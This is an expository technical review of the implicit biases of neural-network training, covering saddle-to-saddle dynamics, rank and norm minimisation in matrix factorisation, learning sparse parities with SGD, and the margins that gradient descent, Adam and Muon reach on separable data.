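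A very small α also slows training, because the gradient vanishes when all the factors are zero and gradient descent takes a long time to move away from a starting point near there. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest α for which the trained model still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of the lazy regime.

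### Rank grows one step at a time

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a number called the singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

Suppose the correct outputs come from a target matrix, and the inputs vary equally in all directions without correlation. Take one component of the target, with strength s, and suppose both layers are already aligned with its directions. The first layer contributes a factor p and the second a factor q, so the network's strength on this component is a = pq. For the loss ½(s − pq)², gradient descent with very small steps gives

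dp/dt = q(s − a) and dq/dt = p(s − a)

By the product rule, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start equal they stay equal, so p² = q² = a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then exponential at rate 2s, and it stops when a reaches s. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the same equation and its solution for a symmetric factorisation. Starting from a₀, a component reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

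With a₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at t = 1.04, and one of strength 1 does so at t = 3.45. At t = 1.04, the weaker component is still below 1% of its final strength. At t = 2, the stronger component is essentially complete and the weaker is at 5%, so the network is close to a matrix of rank one. The loss has fallen from 8.5 to about 0.45 and is changing slowly. Then the weaker component grows and the loss falls to zero.

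In a single-layer linear model trained on the same data, each component follows da/dt = s − a, so both reach half height at t = 0.69 and there is no rank-one stage. The factorised model grows stepwise because it multiplies two small factors, and starting from smaller weights makes the steps more pronounced. With a₀ = 0.000001, its two components reach half height at t = 1.90 and t = 6.91.

In this example the data determine the whole matrix, so both models end at the same matrix. The order in which components grow affects the final function when the data leave some of the matrix undetermined, because training can then fit every example before the later components grow. This is useful when the true matrix has low rank. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that a 20 × 20 matrix of rank two has 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom.

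### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In the example, the weights start near the saddle at zero, move to a second saddle where the network is the best rank-one approximation of the target, and then reach the full solution. The loss stays nearly flat near each saddle and drops quickly between them.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account beyond linear networks. They define a function's simplicity by how few units an architecture needs to express it, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture.

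| Architecture | Unit | A simpler function has |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network | Hidden neuron | Lower rank |
| Fully connected ReLU network | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks, where its slope changes |
| Convolutional network | Filter applied across the input | Fewer filters |
| Self-attention model | Attention head, which combines information across a sequence | Fewer heads |

The argument has three parts. First, any point where a narrow network stops learning also exists in a wider one, for example with the extra units set to zero, and there it is usually a saddle. Second, training preserves some relations between units. Two ReLU units with proportional weights receive proportional gradients, so their weights stay proportional, and a single unit could compute what they compute together. Third, near a saddle, some weights grow much faster than the rest, so the network leaves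 the saddle along a path where it behaves as if it had one or a few more units.

The third step works in two ways. If a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights, the weights grow fastest along the target's strongest component, as in the calculation above. If the output is quadratic in those weights, the unit with the largest starting weights outgrows the others. For example, under dv/dt = v², a value that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99, when one that starts at 0.005 is still below 0.01.

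In simulations, Zhang and colleagues tested predictions that follow from this difference. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus in a simplified self-attention model, because the larger starting values were then closer together, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making the target's components equally strong removed the linear network's intermediate plateaus but not the attention model's. Linear networks also went from saddle to saddle when they started from large weights of low rank, so this behaviour doesn't strictly require small weights.

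The first two parts are theorems that also cover deep networks. The third is partly heuristic, and Zhang and colleagues worked it out only for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, trained with very small steps. Their support for ReLU and deep networks comes from simulations. In their counterexample, a network with tanh units starts by growing weights of rank one, but proportional weights don't stay proportional, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle.

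### ReLU networks and gradient noise

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved how training proceeds from start to finish for two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs have length one and are all at right angles to each other. As the scale of the initial weights goes to zero, training becomes a series of jumps between saddles. At each jump, one new neuron switches on and fits all the remaining examples on which it is active, then stops changing. An algorithm computes the saddles and jump times from the initial weights and the data without training the network. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

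The final weights have a squared norm proportional to √n, which is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Town and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training usually doesn't reach the exact minimum unless the width is exponential in n. Their result covers widths from about log n up to far below 2^(n/2), which is about four billion for 64 examples. The requirement that the inputs be orthogonal is much more restrictive, since n orthogonal inputs need at least n dimensions.

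*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses only the escape from the saddle at zero. Along the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. The guaranteed factor is only two at the sixteenth layer, so the proven preference for low rank is weak.

All these results assume gradients without sampling noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise of random batches and finds that the network still learns components in order of strength, though each takes longer. The noise along a component is small at first, because small weights multiply it, and peaks before the network has fully learned the component. If the labels are exact, the noise then vanishes because the error on every example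 does. Noisy labels keep the weights fluctuating around the solution.

The analysis assumes aligned and balanced layers, but experiments without those assumptions gave qualitatively similar results. Each batch was a fresh sample from a distribution that determines the target, so the work is more about the order of learning than the choice among perfect fits. Noise can affect that choice, and Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 result that it makes solutions sparser in networks like those of Woodworth and colleagues.

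### Norms or rank

A matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute values. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, with small enough starting weights and step size, finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Woodworth and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide factorisations when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. Matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, doesn't satisfy that condition.

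In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) found a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem on which training drives every norm to infinity. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower-right entry is 0, and the upper-left entry x is unknown, so every perfect completion has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But under gradient descent with very small steps and balanced layers, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign. If it starts positive, x times the lower-right entry must always exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries. As training pushes the lower-right entry towards 0 and that product towards 1, x must grow without limit.

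The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix gets closer to rank one as x grows. Common random initialisations give a positive determinant half the time, and making the initial weights smaller doesn't change its sign.

The problem also occurs when the lower-right entry is not exactly zero. If it is 0.1, a positive determinant requires x to be at least 10, so the nuclear norm is at least 10.1. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.1.

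The norm account could still account for the case where the lower-right entry is 0.1 if training minimises the norm only among the matrices it can reach. Among completions with a non-negative determinant, the smallest nuclear norm is at x = 10, which is also the rank-one completion. But this restriction doesn't remove the counterexample to the 2017 conjecture that Li and colleagues report, because their counterexample is for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, whose determinants can't be negative anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that the conjecture is false in general, because gradient descent may find a solution of even lower rank.

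Razin and Cohen propose rank minimisation as a better description. They found a similar preference for low rank in experiments with tensors, arrays with more than two dimensions, whose factorisations correspond to a type of nonlinear network. Rank alone doesn't determine which solution is selected either. In the regression w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the solutions (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) each have one non-zero weight, but gradient descent from small weights selects only the second.

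Li and colleagues' account covers both cases because it describes the path of training instead of a quantity that the final solution minimises. They compare gradient descent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, an algorithm that first finds a rank-one solution. If that solution doesn't minimise the loss, the algorithm adds one component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, then repeats. They show that gradient descent from infinitesimally small weights follows the same path under some assumptions, including that this direction is always unique. In the regression, the second weight has the larger gradient at the start, so it grows first and fits the example alone.

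The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the lowest rank, and which description fits best also depends on the data. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) reports that training shifts from favouring low nuclear norm to favouring low rank as shared rows and columns link more of the observed entries. When the entries form separate groups, training generally finds neither the smallest nuclear norm nor the lowest rank.

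## Learning a parity hidden among many input bits

In a sparse parity problem, each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner knows k but not which bits matter, and finding only some of them doesn't help it predict the label. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares this to a light bulb wired to k of many switches, where flipping any one of the k turns the light on or off. Someone who watches only k − 1 of those switches can't predict whether the light is on, because the last one reverses it half the time.

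With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate rules. Any two rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages zero and they are orthogonal as functions. A guess that includes only two of the three correct bits is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip.

### What a few examples determine

Suppose a Bayesian learner gives each of the 19,600 candidates the same prior probability. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so fifteen examples leave 0.6 wrong candidates on average, and twenty leave 0.02. After twenty examples, the posterior almost always assigns all its probability to the correct rule.

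Kernel regression needs far more examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that for any rotation-invariant kernel, including the NTK of a fully connected network, parities are eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues depend only on how many bits the parity uses. All 19,600 candidates therefore have the same eigenvalue. In Canatar and colleagues' formula, kernel regression recovers an equal share of each component with the same eigenvalue, and the shares of all components add up to at most n, the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, it recovers at most 1,000/19,600 of the correct parity, or about 5%.

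*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) reaches a similar bound without that formula or the symmetry. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions that doesn't depend on the labels. The projections of orthogonal functions of length 1 onto such a space have squared lengths that add up to at most n. The 19,600 candidate parities are orthogonal and have length 1, so on average over the candidates, the best function in the space captures at most n/19,600 of the target's squared length. Reducing the average mean squared error to 10% therefore takes at least 17,640 examples, even if the inputs are chosen in advance.

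*The Eigenlearning Framework* shows that a rotation-invariant kernel needs exponentially many examples to learn the parity of all d bits, even though there is only one candidate. It needs this many because so many other parities have eigenvalues at least as large.

### How SGD finds the bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30, using ordinary SGD with fresh examples at every step. They tested batches of 1 to 1,024 examples and fifteen network designs, from single neurons to ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates.

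A ReLU network with only ten hidden units also learned a three-bit parity among 50 bits. Its initial NTK is built from 520 functions, one for each weight. By the projection argument, kernel regression with that kernel could capture at most 2.7% of an average candidate parity, however many examples it had, so the network must have learned features. Training may still have required a lot of data, since 100,000 steps with batches of 32 would use 3.2 million examples.

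The evidence suggests that SGD doesn't find the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples SGD drew. Widening a network to as many as three million hidden units also didn't produce the speed-up expected from running that many random searches in parallel.

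Barak and colleagues attribute the success to a small signal in the gradient. The signal appears in a single ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, trained with the loss −y f(x), which is low when the output agrees with the label y. The gradient for weight i is minus the average of y xᵢ, counting only inputs whose bits have a positive sum. The term y xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ then appears twice and cancels, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones, so the relevant weights get larger gradients.

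| Relevant bits, out of 51 | Gradient on relevant weights | Gradient on other weights | Examples needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 300 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | nearly 900,000 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that measuring an average to precision γ takes about 1/γ² examples. In general, the difference shrinks as d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples grows as d^(k−1). When k is odd, this neuron gets no signal, because flipping every bit changes the sign of the sum but not the sign of a product of k − 1 bits. Adding a bias to the neuron breaks this symmetry.

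The loss stays flat while this signal accumulates, because the output barely correlates with the label until the relevant weights outgrow the others. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily throughout the plateau, and faster than when training on noise.

They also calculated the length of the plateau for a simplified network that multiplies k sums, each over a separate group of bits containing one relevant bit. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight v follows dv/dt = v² on the same loss, so v = 1/(1 − t). The other weights don't change, and they add noise of about √m to a sum over m bits. With 10,000 bits per group, the noise is about 100, and v doesn't reach 100 until t = 0.99. Since v becomes infinite at t = 1, the network spends about 99% of its training time with accuracy near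 chance.

The proof for ReLU networks covers fewer settings than the experiments. It requires particular starting weights, an even k and batches of about d^k examples, which are large enough to reveal the relevant bits in one step. The experiments worked even with one example per batch. On larger problems with a constant learning rate, the number of steps grew faster than predicted by the power law fitted to smaller problems.

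### The statistical query bound

The statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, gives a limit on how much faster a gradient method could be. An SQ learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to τ. Because the candidates are orthogonal, the function can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the same answer is within τ of the correct average, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.1, that is 100 of the 19,600, and the learner needs about 196 queries. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order d^k.

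A gradient is also a list of averages, one for each weight. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses this to show that methods that use approximate gradients are SQ algorithms, so the bound applies to them for any network architecture.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that sign SGD can reach this bound up to logarithmic factors when k is fixed. Sign SGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, as Adam does if ε is zero and its running averages include only the current gradient. Their version also treats gradients below a threshold as zero and uses weight decay to shrink all the weights at every step.

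Each neuron in the network raises a weighted sum of the bits to the power k, with weights that start at +1 or −1. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is zero for irrelevant bits, so those weights decay exponentially. In about half the neurons, the gradient step on each relevant weight exactly cancels the decay. In the rest, it adds to the decay, and all the neuron's weights shrink toward zero. After a number of steps proportional to log d, the surviving neurons respond only to the relevant bits, and the sum of their outputs has the same sign as the parity.

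The batches must be large enough to give the right signs, which takes about d^(k−1) examples in total. Barak and colleagues' proof required about d^(k+1). For three bits out of 50, these counts are 2,500 and 6.25 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) note in *SGD learning on neural networks* that a kernel method can learn a k-bit parity from about d^k examples. So on a pure parity, SGD has been proven to need fewer examples than a kernel method by a factor of only about d, although the kernel method also needs a far larger network.

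Kou and colleagues' result depends on an activation function that matches k and on each relevant feature being a single input coordinate. They warn that sign SGD may do less well if the data come in an unknown coordinate system. The result also doesn't directly cover Adam, and there is less evidence on how Adam learns parities. Using SGD, Barak and colleagues could train small transformers on only a few of the smallest parities. They succeeded on more with Adam, tuning only its learning rate, but didn't investigate why.

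### Precise gradients and reused examples

If +1 and −1 are rewritten as 0 and 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per input bit that equals 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Gaussian elimination solves about d such equations in roughly d³ operations, however many bits are relevant. This doesn't violate the SQ bound, because Gaussian elimination uses individual examples, which contain information that noisy averages lose.

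The bound also doesn't apply to SGD if its gradients are precise enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that SGD can then imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, though the required precision depends on the batch size. With coarser gradients, SGD is no more powerful than an SQ learner. The imitation requires specially designed networks. Barak and colleagues' networks evidently weren't running Gaussian elimination, since they still learned when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, and Gaussian elimination fails with far less noise.

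More precise gradients can also make up for having fewer hidden units. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a single gradient of one neuron, averaged over all inputs, identifies any k-bit parity if it is accurate enough. With about d^(k−1) hidden units, the allowed error in the gradient can stay the same as d grows.

Reusing examples is a more ordinary way to depart from the SQ model. Barak and colleagues found that SGD with weight decay could learn parities from a fixed training set much smaller than d^k, sometimes generalising only long after it had fitted the set. Training failed when the set was too small. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples reduces the number needed from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2) for k of at least 2. For three bits out of 50, that would be about 350 examples, still many more than the Bayesian learner needs.

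### Staircase targets

Adding terms to a parity can make it easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues compare the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, where the four bits are again hidden among d input bits. The staircase's first term gives x₁ a strong gradient from the start. Once the network has a large weight on x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ almost as easy to find as a single-bit term would, and the same happens with x₃ and x₄. With the product alone, SGD has to find all four bits at once.

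The leap of a target measures this difficulty. Put the target's terms in the most favourable order and count how many new bits each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, so it is 4 for the product and 1 for the staircase. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network trained on one fresh example per step needs about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about d steps for a leap of 1. With six relevant bits, the approximate numbers of examples are:

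| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d |

For d = 50, d⁶ is about 16 billion. Kernel regression can't benefit from the extra terms because its prediction is linear in the labels. Its fit to a sum of terms is the sum of its fits to each term, so learning x₁ doesn't help it learn x₁x₂. For staircases, the eigenvalue of a hard component therefore badly overstates how long a network takes to learn it. Karkada and colleagues' experiments couldn't show this because they used single polynomials.

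Abbe and colleagues tested the conjecture with d = 100 input bits and a target of four terms, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The loss fell in four stages separated by plateaus, the same saddle-to-saddle pattern as in factorised linear models. The stages took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. By the same formula, a parity of 14 bits on its own would take about d¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

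Their proofs cover only part of the conjecture. They apply to Gaussian inputs and certain nested targets, and they train the two layers separately while keeping the first layer's weights within bounds. The conjecture also excludes exceptional choices of the terms' coefficients. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning in a number of steps proportional to d.

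Intermediate information can also come from outside the target. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which takes about d examples to learn instead of the d² conjectured for three bits.

With real-valued labels, a large leap isn't always an obstacle. After SGD takes a step on an example with label y, the weights depend on y, so a second gradient on the same example contains terms in y². These terms can be correlated with features that y is not. For a Gaussian input z, for example, the label z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z² − 1, but the square of the label is correlated with it. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a transformation of the labels that lowers the leap to at most 2, so about d examples are enough to learn polynomials in a fixed number of hidden directions. *Neural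 Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports a similarly low requirement for a wider class of functions of a few directions. Squaring the label doesn't help with a parity, because y² is always 1.

### Solutions that SGD cannot reach in time

The gap between what the data determine and what SGD can find is much wider for a parity of 25 bits out of 50. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ candidates, so a Bayesian learner that gives them equal prior weight needs a few more than 47 examples. An SQ learner with tolerance 0.1 needs over 10¹² queries. A ReLU network with 25 hidden units can compute the parity, so the difficulty isn't in representing it.

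A Bayesian learner whose prior is over network weights would need more examples than one that considers only parities. Barak and colleagues note that a network with random weights has an exponentially small chance of correlating noticeably with a sparse parity. But a learner needs only about d extra examples to overcome a prior probability of 2^(−d), so the data could still be enough to make the posterior favour the parity. Finding the parity may still require too much computation. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result for mean-field Langevin dynamics, a form of noisy gradient descent on very wide networks that settles into a distribution resembling a posterior. It learns parities from about d examples, but the guarantee requires a width and number of steps that grow as e^d, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for d = 50.

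This limits what singular learning theory can predict about SGD. Free energy, which ranks regions of weight space by their posterior probability, has no term for the time training takes to reach them. Even a correctly calculated posterior could therefore favour a parity that SGD never finds.

Gradient descent can fail to learn a parity for reasons other than bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that a tree-shaped network learning the parity of all d bits has no minimum-norm local minima that aren't global. From a half-learned state, there is a path along which the loss falls, but every such path has order at least d/2, so the loss is almost perfectly flat where the path starts. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) points out that a computer rounds gradients below its precision to zero, and gradient descent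 then stops moving.

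## Gradient descent and Adam on separable data

In the regression w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, training ends at finite weights because some weights fit the example exactly. A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, and the usual classification loss has no minimum when the classifier can separate the data. The weights then grow without bound under both gradient descent and Adam, but in different directions.

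### Why the weights grow without limit

A linear classifier gives the input x the score w · x and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let s be the score times the correct label, so that s is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on this input is log(1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose some weights make s positive on every training example. Doubling those weights doubles every s, which lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity from any starting point. The norm grows without bound because gradient descent with such a step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, and here the gradient isn't zero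 at any finite weights, since moving in a separating direction always reduces the loss.

Multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change any predicted label, so only their direction matters. Directions can be compared by their margin, which is the smallest s over the training examples when the weights are scaled to norm 1.

### The largest Euclidean margin

When s is large, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−s). If two examples have s = 10 and s = 12, the first contributes about seven times as much as the second. If the weights then become ten times longer without changing direction, the ratio grows to about 500 million. Eventually only the examples with the smallest s, the support vectors, affect the direction of the weights.

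From then on, every step is a sum of positive multiples of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label. These steps add up to an infinite length, so they outweigh the starting weights, and the limiting direction is also such a sum. Soudry and colleagues point out that this is exactly the optimality condition for the largest Euclidean margin. They proved that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example an s of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm appears because the weights' growth rate falls exponentially with their length. The error in the direction shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, while the loss shrinks much faster, as 1/t.

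With a single training example, the input (1, 2) with label +1, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore point in that direction from the first step. Weights that start at (1, 0) become (1 + c, 2c), where c grows from 0 during training. They give a new point (3, −2) the score 3 − c, which is positive until c reaches 3. At c = 3 the training example has s = 16, and with very small steps, reaching this point takes about 1.8 million units of time. If the weights start at (3, 0), the new point's label changes only when s = 48, after about 1.4 × 10²⁰ units. The starting point's effect disappears in the limit, unlike in regression, where it is permanent, but a practical run may never get near the limit.

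Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why training can still improve a classifier after the training error reaches zero. The validation loss may rise meanwhile, because growing weights increase the loss on any validation example the classifier still gets wrong.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes, at the same 1/log t rate, and Baek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof for SGD with any batch size. But Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result can fail if the loss falls too slowly as s grows. Vardi connects the result to generalisation through margin bounds, which guarantee low test error for linear classifiers with a large enough margin.

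### Adam and the maximum norm

On the same example, full-batch Adam with ε = 0 moves both weights by equal amounts, as it did in the regression, so its direction from (0, 0) is (1, 1). The new point (3, −2) scores −1 with gradient descent's weights (1, 2) and +1 with Adam's weights (1, 1), so the two algorithms give it opposite labels.

| Direction | Euclidean margin | Maximum-norm margin | Label of (3, −2) |
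|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), gradient descent | 5/√5 = 2.24 | 5/2 = 2.5 | −1 |
| (1, 1), Adam with ε = 0 | 3/√2 = 2.12 | 3/1 = 3 | +1 |

The maximum norm is the size of the largest weight. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that full-batch Adam without a stability constant reaches the largest maximum-norm margin on any separable dataset. The proof assumes that β₁ is no larger than β₂ and places mild conditions on the starting point and learning rate.

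To see why, suppose each step moves every weight by the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. Let S be the sum of the learning rates so far and γ the largest possible maximum-norm margin. Some direction with all its entries between −1 and 1 raises every s at a rate of at least γ, so moving along it makes the loss fall at least as fast as e^(−γS). No direction with entries in that range lowers the loss faster than moving each weight against the sign of its gradient, so Adam's simplified steps lower it at least as quickly. The smallest s is therefore at least about γS. The largest weight is at most about S, so the margin is close to γ. The hard part of the proof is showing that Adam's running averages don't invalidate this calculation.

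How fast Adam approaches the largest margin depends on how its learning rate decays. If the learning rate is proportional to 1/√t, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the gap to the largest margin shrinks as t^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many steps. If the learning rate is proportional to 1/t, the bound shrinks only as 1/log t. Adam is faster than gradient descent partly because it divides by the size of the gradient, which keeps its steps from vanishing as the gradient shrinks. Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent can converge to the margin it maximizes at a rate of log(t)/√t if its step sizes grow to compensate for the shrinking gradients.

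Papers use different names for Adam's margin. Most call it the "ℓ∞ margin" (the maximum-norm margin), after the norm used to scale the weights. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "ℓ₁ margin", after the dual norm, which measures distances between inputs. In the example, the coordinates of (1, 2) have to change by a total of 3 to reach Adam's boundary. Below, "Euclidean" and "maximum-norm" always refer to the norm of the weights.

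### What a positive stability constant does

When ε is above zero, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, as in the regression, so it tends to the separator with the largest Euclidean margin. The theorems therefore give different limits for ε = 0 and ε > 0, although the two algorithms are nearly the same.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long each phase lasts for full-batch Adam with a small ε and a learning rate proportional to t^(−a).

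| Learning-rate decay | Steps until updates resemble gradient descent | Steps until the Euclidean margin passes a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 < a < 1 | A power of log(1/ε) | A power of 1/ε |
| a = 1 | A power of 1/ε | Exponential in a power of 1/ε |

The target in the last column is larger than the Euclidean margin of every maximum-norm solution. The second phase is much longer because the weights already have a norm of about log(1/ε) when it begins. They have to move a comparable distance to change direction, and the distance gradient descent covers on separable data grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

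On the one-example problem, Adam without its running averages, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a constant learning rate of 0.001, takes about 6,000 steps to bring the gradients down to the size of ε. The weights are then near (6, 6). In exact arithmetic, the predicted label of (3, −2) doesn't change until the weights reach about (12.4, 18.6), which takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ steps. In double-precision arithmetic, the label never changes, because the updates become too small to alter the stored weights before they reach that point.

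### One-example batches and weight decay

Full-batch Adam averages the gradients of all the examples and then squares the result. With one example per batch, Adam squares each example's gradient before averaging, so gradients of opposite sign no longer cancel in the denominator of the update.

Baek and colleagues isolated this effect with four positive examples: (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). The coordinates within each example have the same absolute value, so the squared gradients are the same for all four weights. Adam on one example at a time therefore divides every weight's update by nearly the same number, and it converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, (19, 13, 11, 5). Full-batch Adam converges to a maximum-norm solution, and all such solutions have equal first and second weights.

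The theorem for data with equal-sized coordinates assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the learning rate decays with an exponent between 2/3 and 1. For most datasets, whose coordinates differ in size, Baek and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Adam with β₂ close to 1 and found that it maximises a margin under a norm that depends on the data. In an experiment with ten Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one example per step ended closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did. Signum, which moves each coordinate by the same amount according to the sign of the averaged gradient, still maximises the margin under the maximum norm at every batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1.

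AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, also shrinks every weight w by ηλw at each step, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. This keeps the weights finite. Xie and Li showed in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) that if AdamW with ε = 0 converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. At a weight of size 1/λ, the shrinkage cancels an Adam step of η. For the example (1, 2) and λ = 0.01, the constrained minimum is at (100, 100), which is in the same direction as the solution Adam selects without weight decay.

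At those weights, however, the gradient would be about e^(−300), far below any practical ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's updates balance the decay at about (4.45, 8.52), which gives (3, −2) a negative label, as gradient descent does. Weight decay gradually removes the component left over from the first phase, while the late updates rebuild the weights along (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.001, this takes on the order of 100,000 steps, so weight decay can make the late phase happen within an ordinary training run. The label also depends on the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.1, the balance is at about (5.03, 6.69), and the label is still positive.

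### Deep networks, Muon and the learning-rate schedule

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. An L-layer ReLU network without biases is one example. A homogeneous network's predicted labels depend only on the direction of its weights, so the margin can still be defined by fixing the norm of the weights, but maximising it is no longer a convex problem.

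Tsilivis and colleagues studied steepest descent, which takes the step of a given size that reduces the loss fastest. Measuring step size with the Euclidean norm gives gradient descent, and using the maximum norm gives sign descent. They proved that, with very small steps, a smoothed version of the corresponding margin never falls once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. Any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for that margin. This guarantee is weaker than the linear result, because in a network a point can satisfy these conditions without being even a local optimum.

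*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to Adam with ε = 0 and to Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices. Adam again favours the maximum-norm margin. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1, much as sign descent makes all the gradient's entries the same size. The norm for Muon's margin is the largest singular value in any layer. Both results assume that the direction of the weights converges, that the network is smooth (which excludes ordinary ReLU units), and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1).

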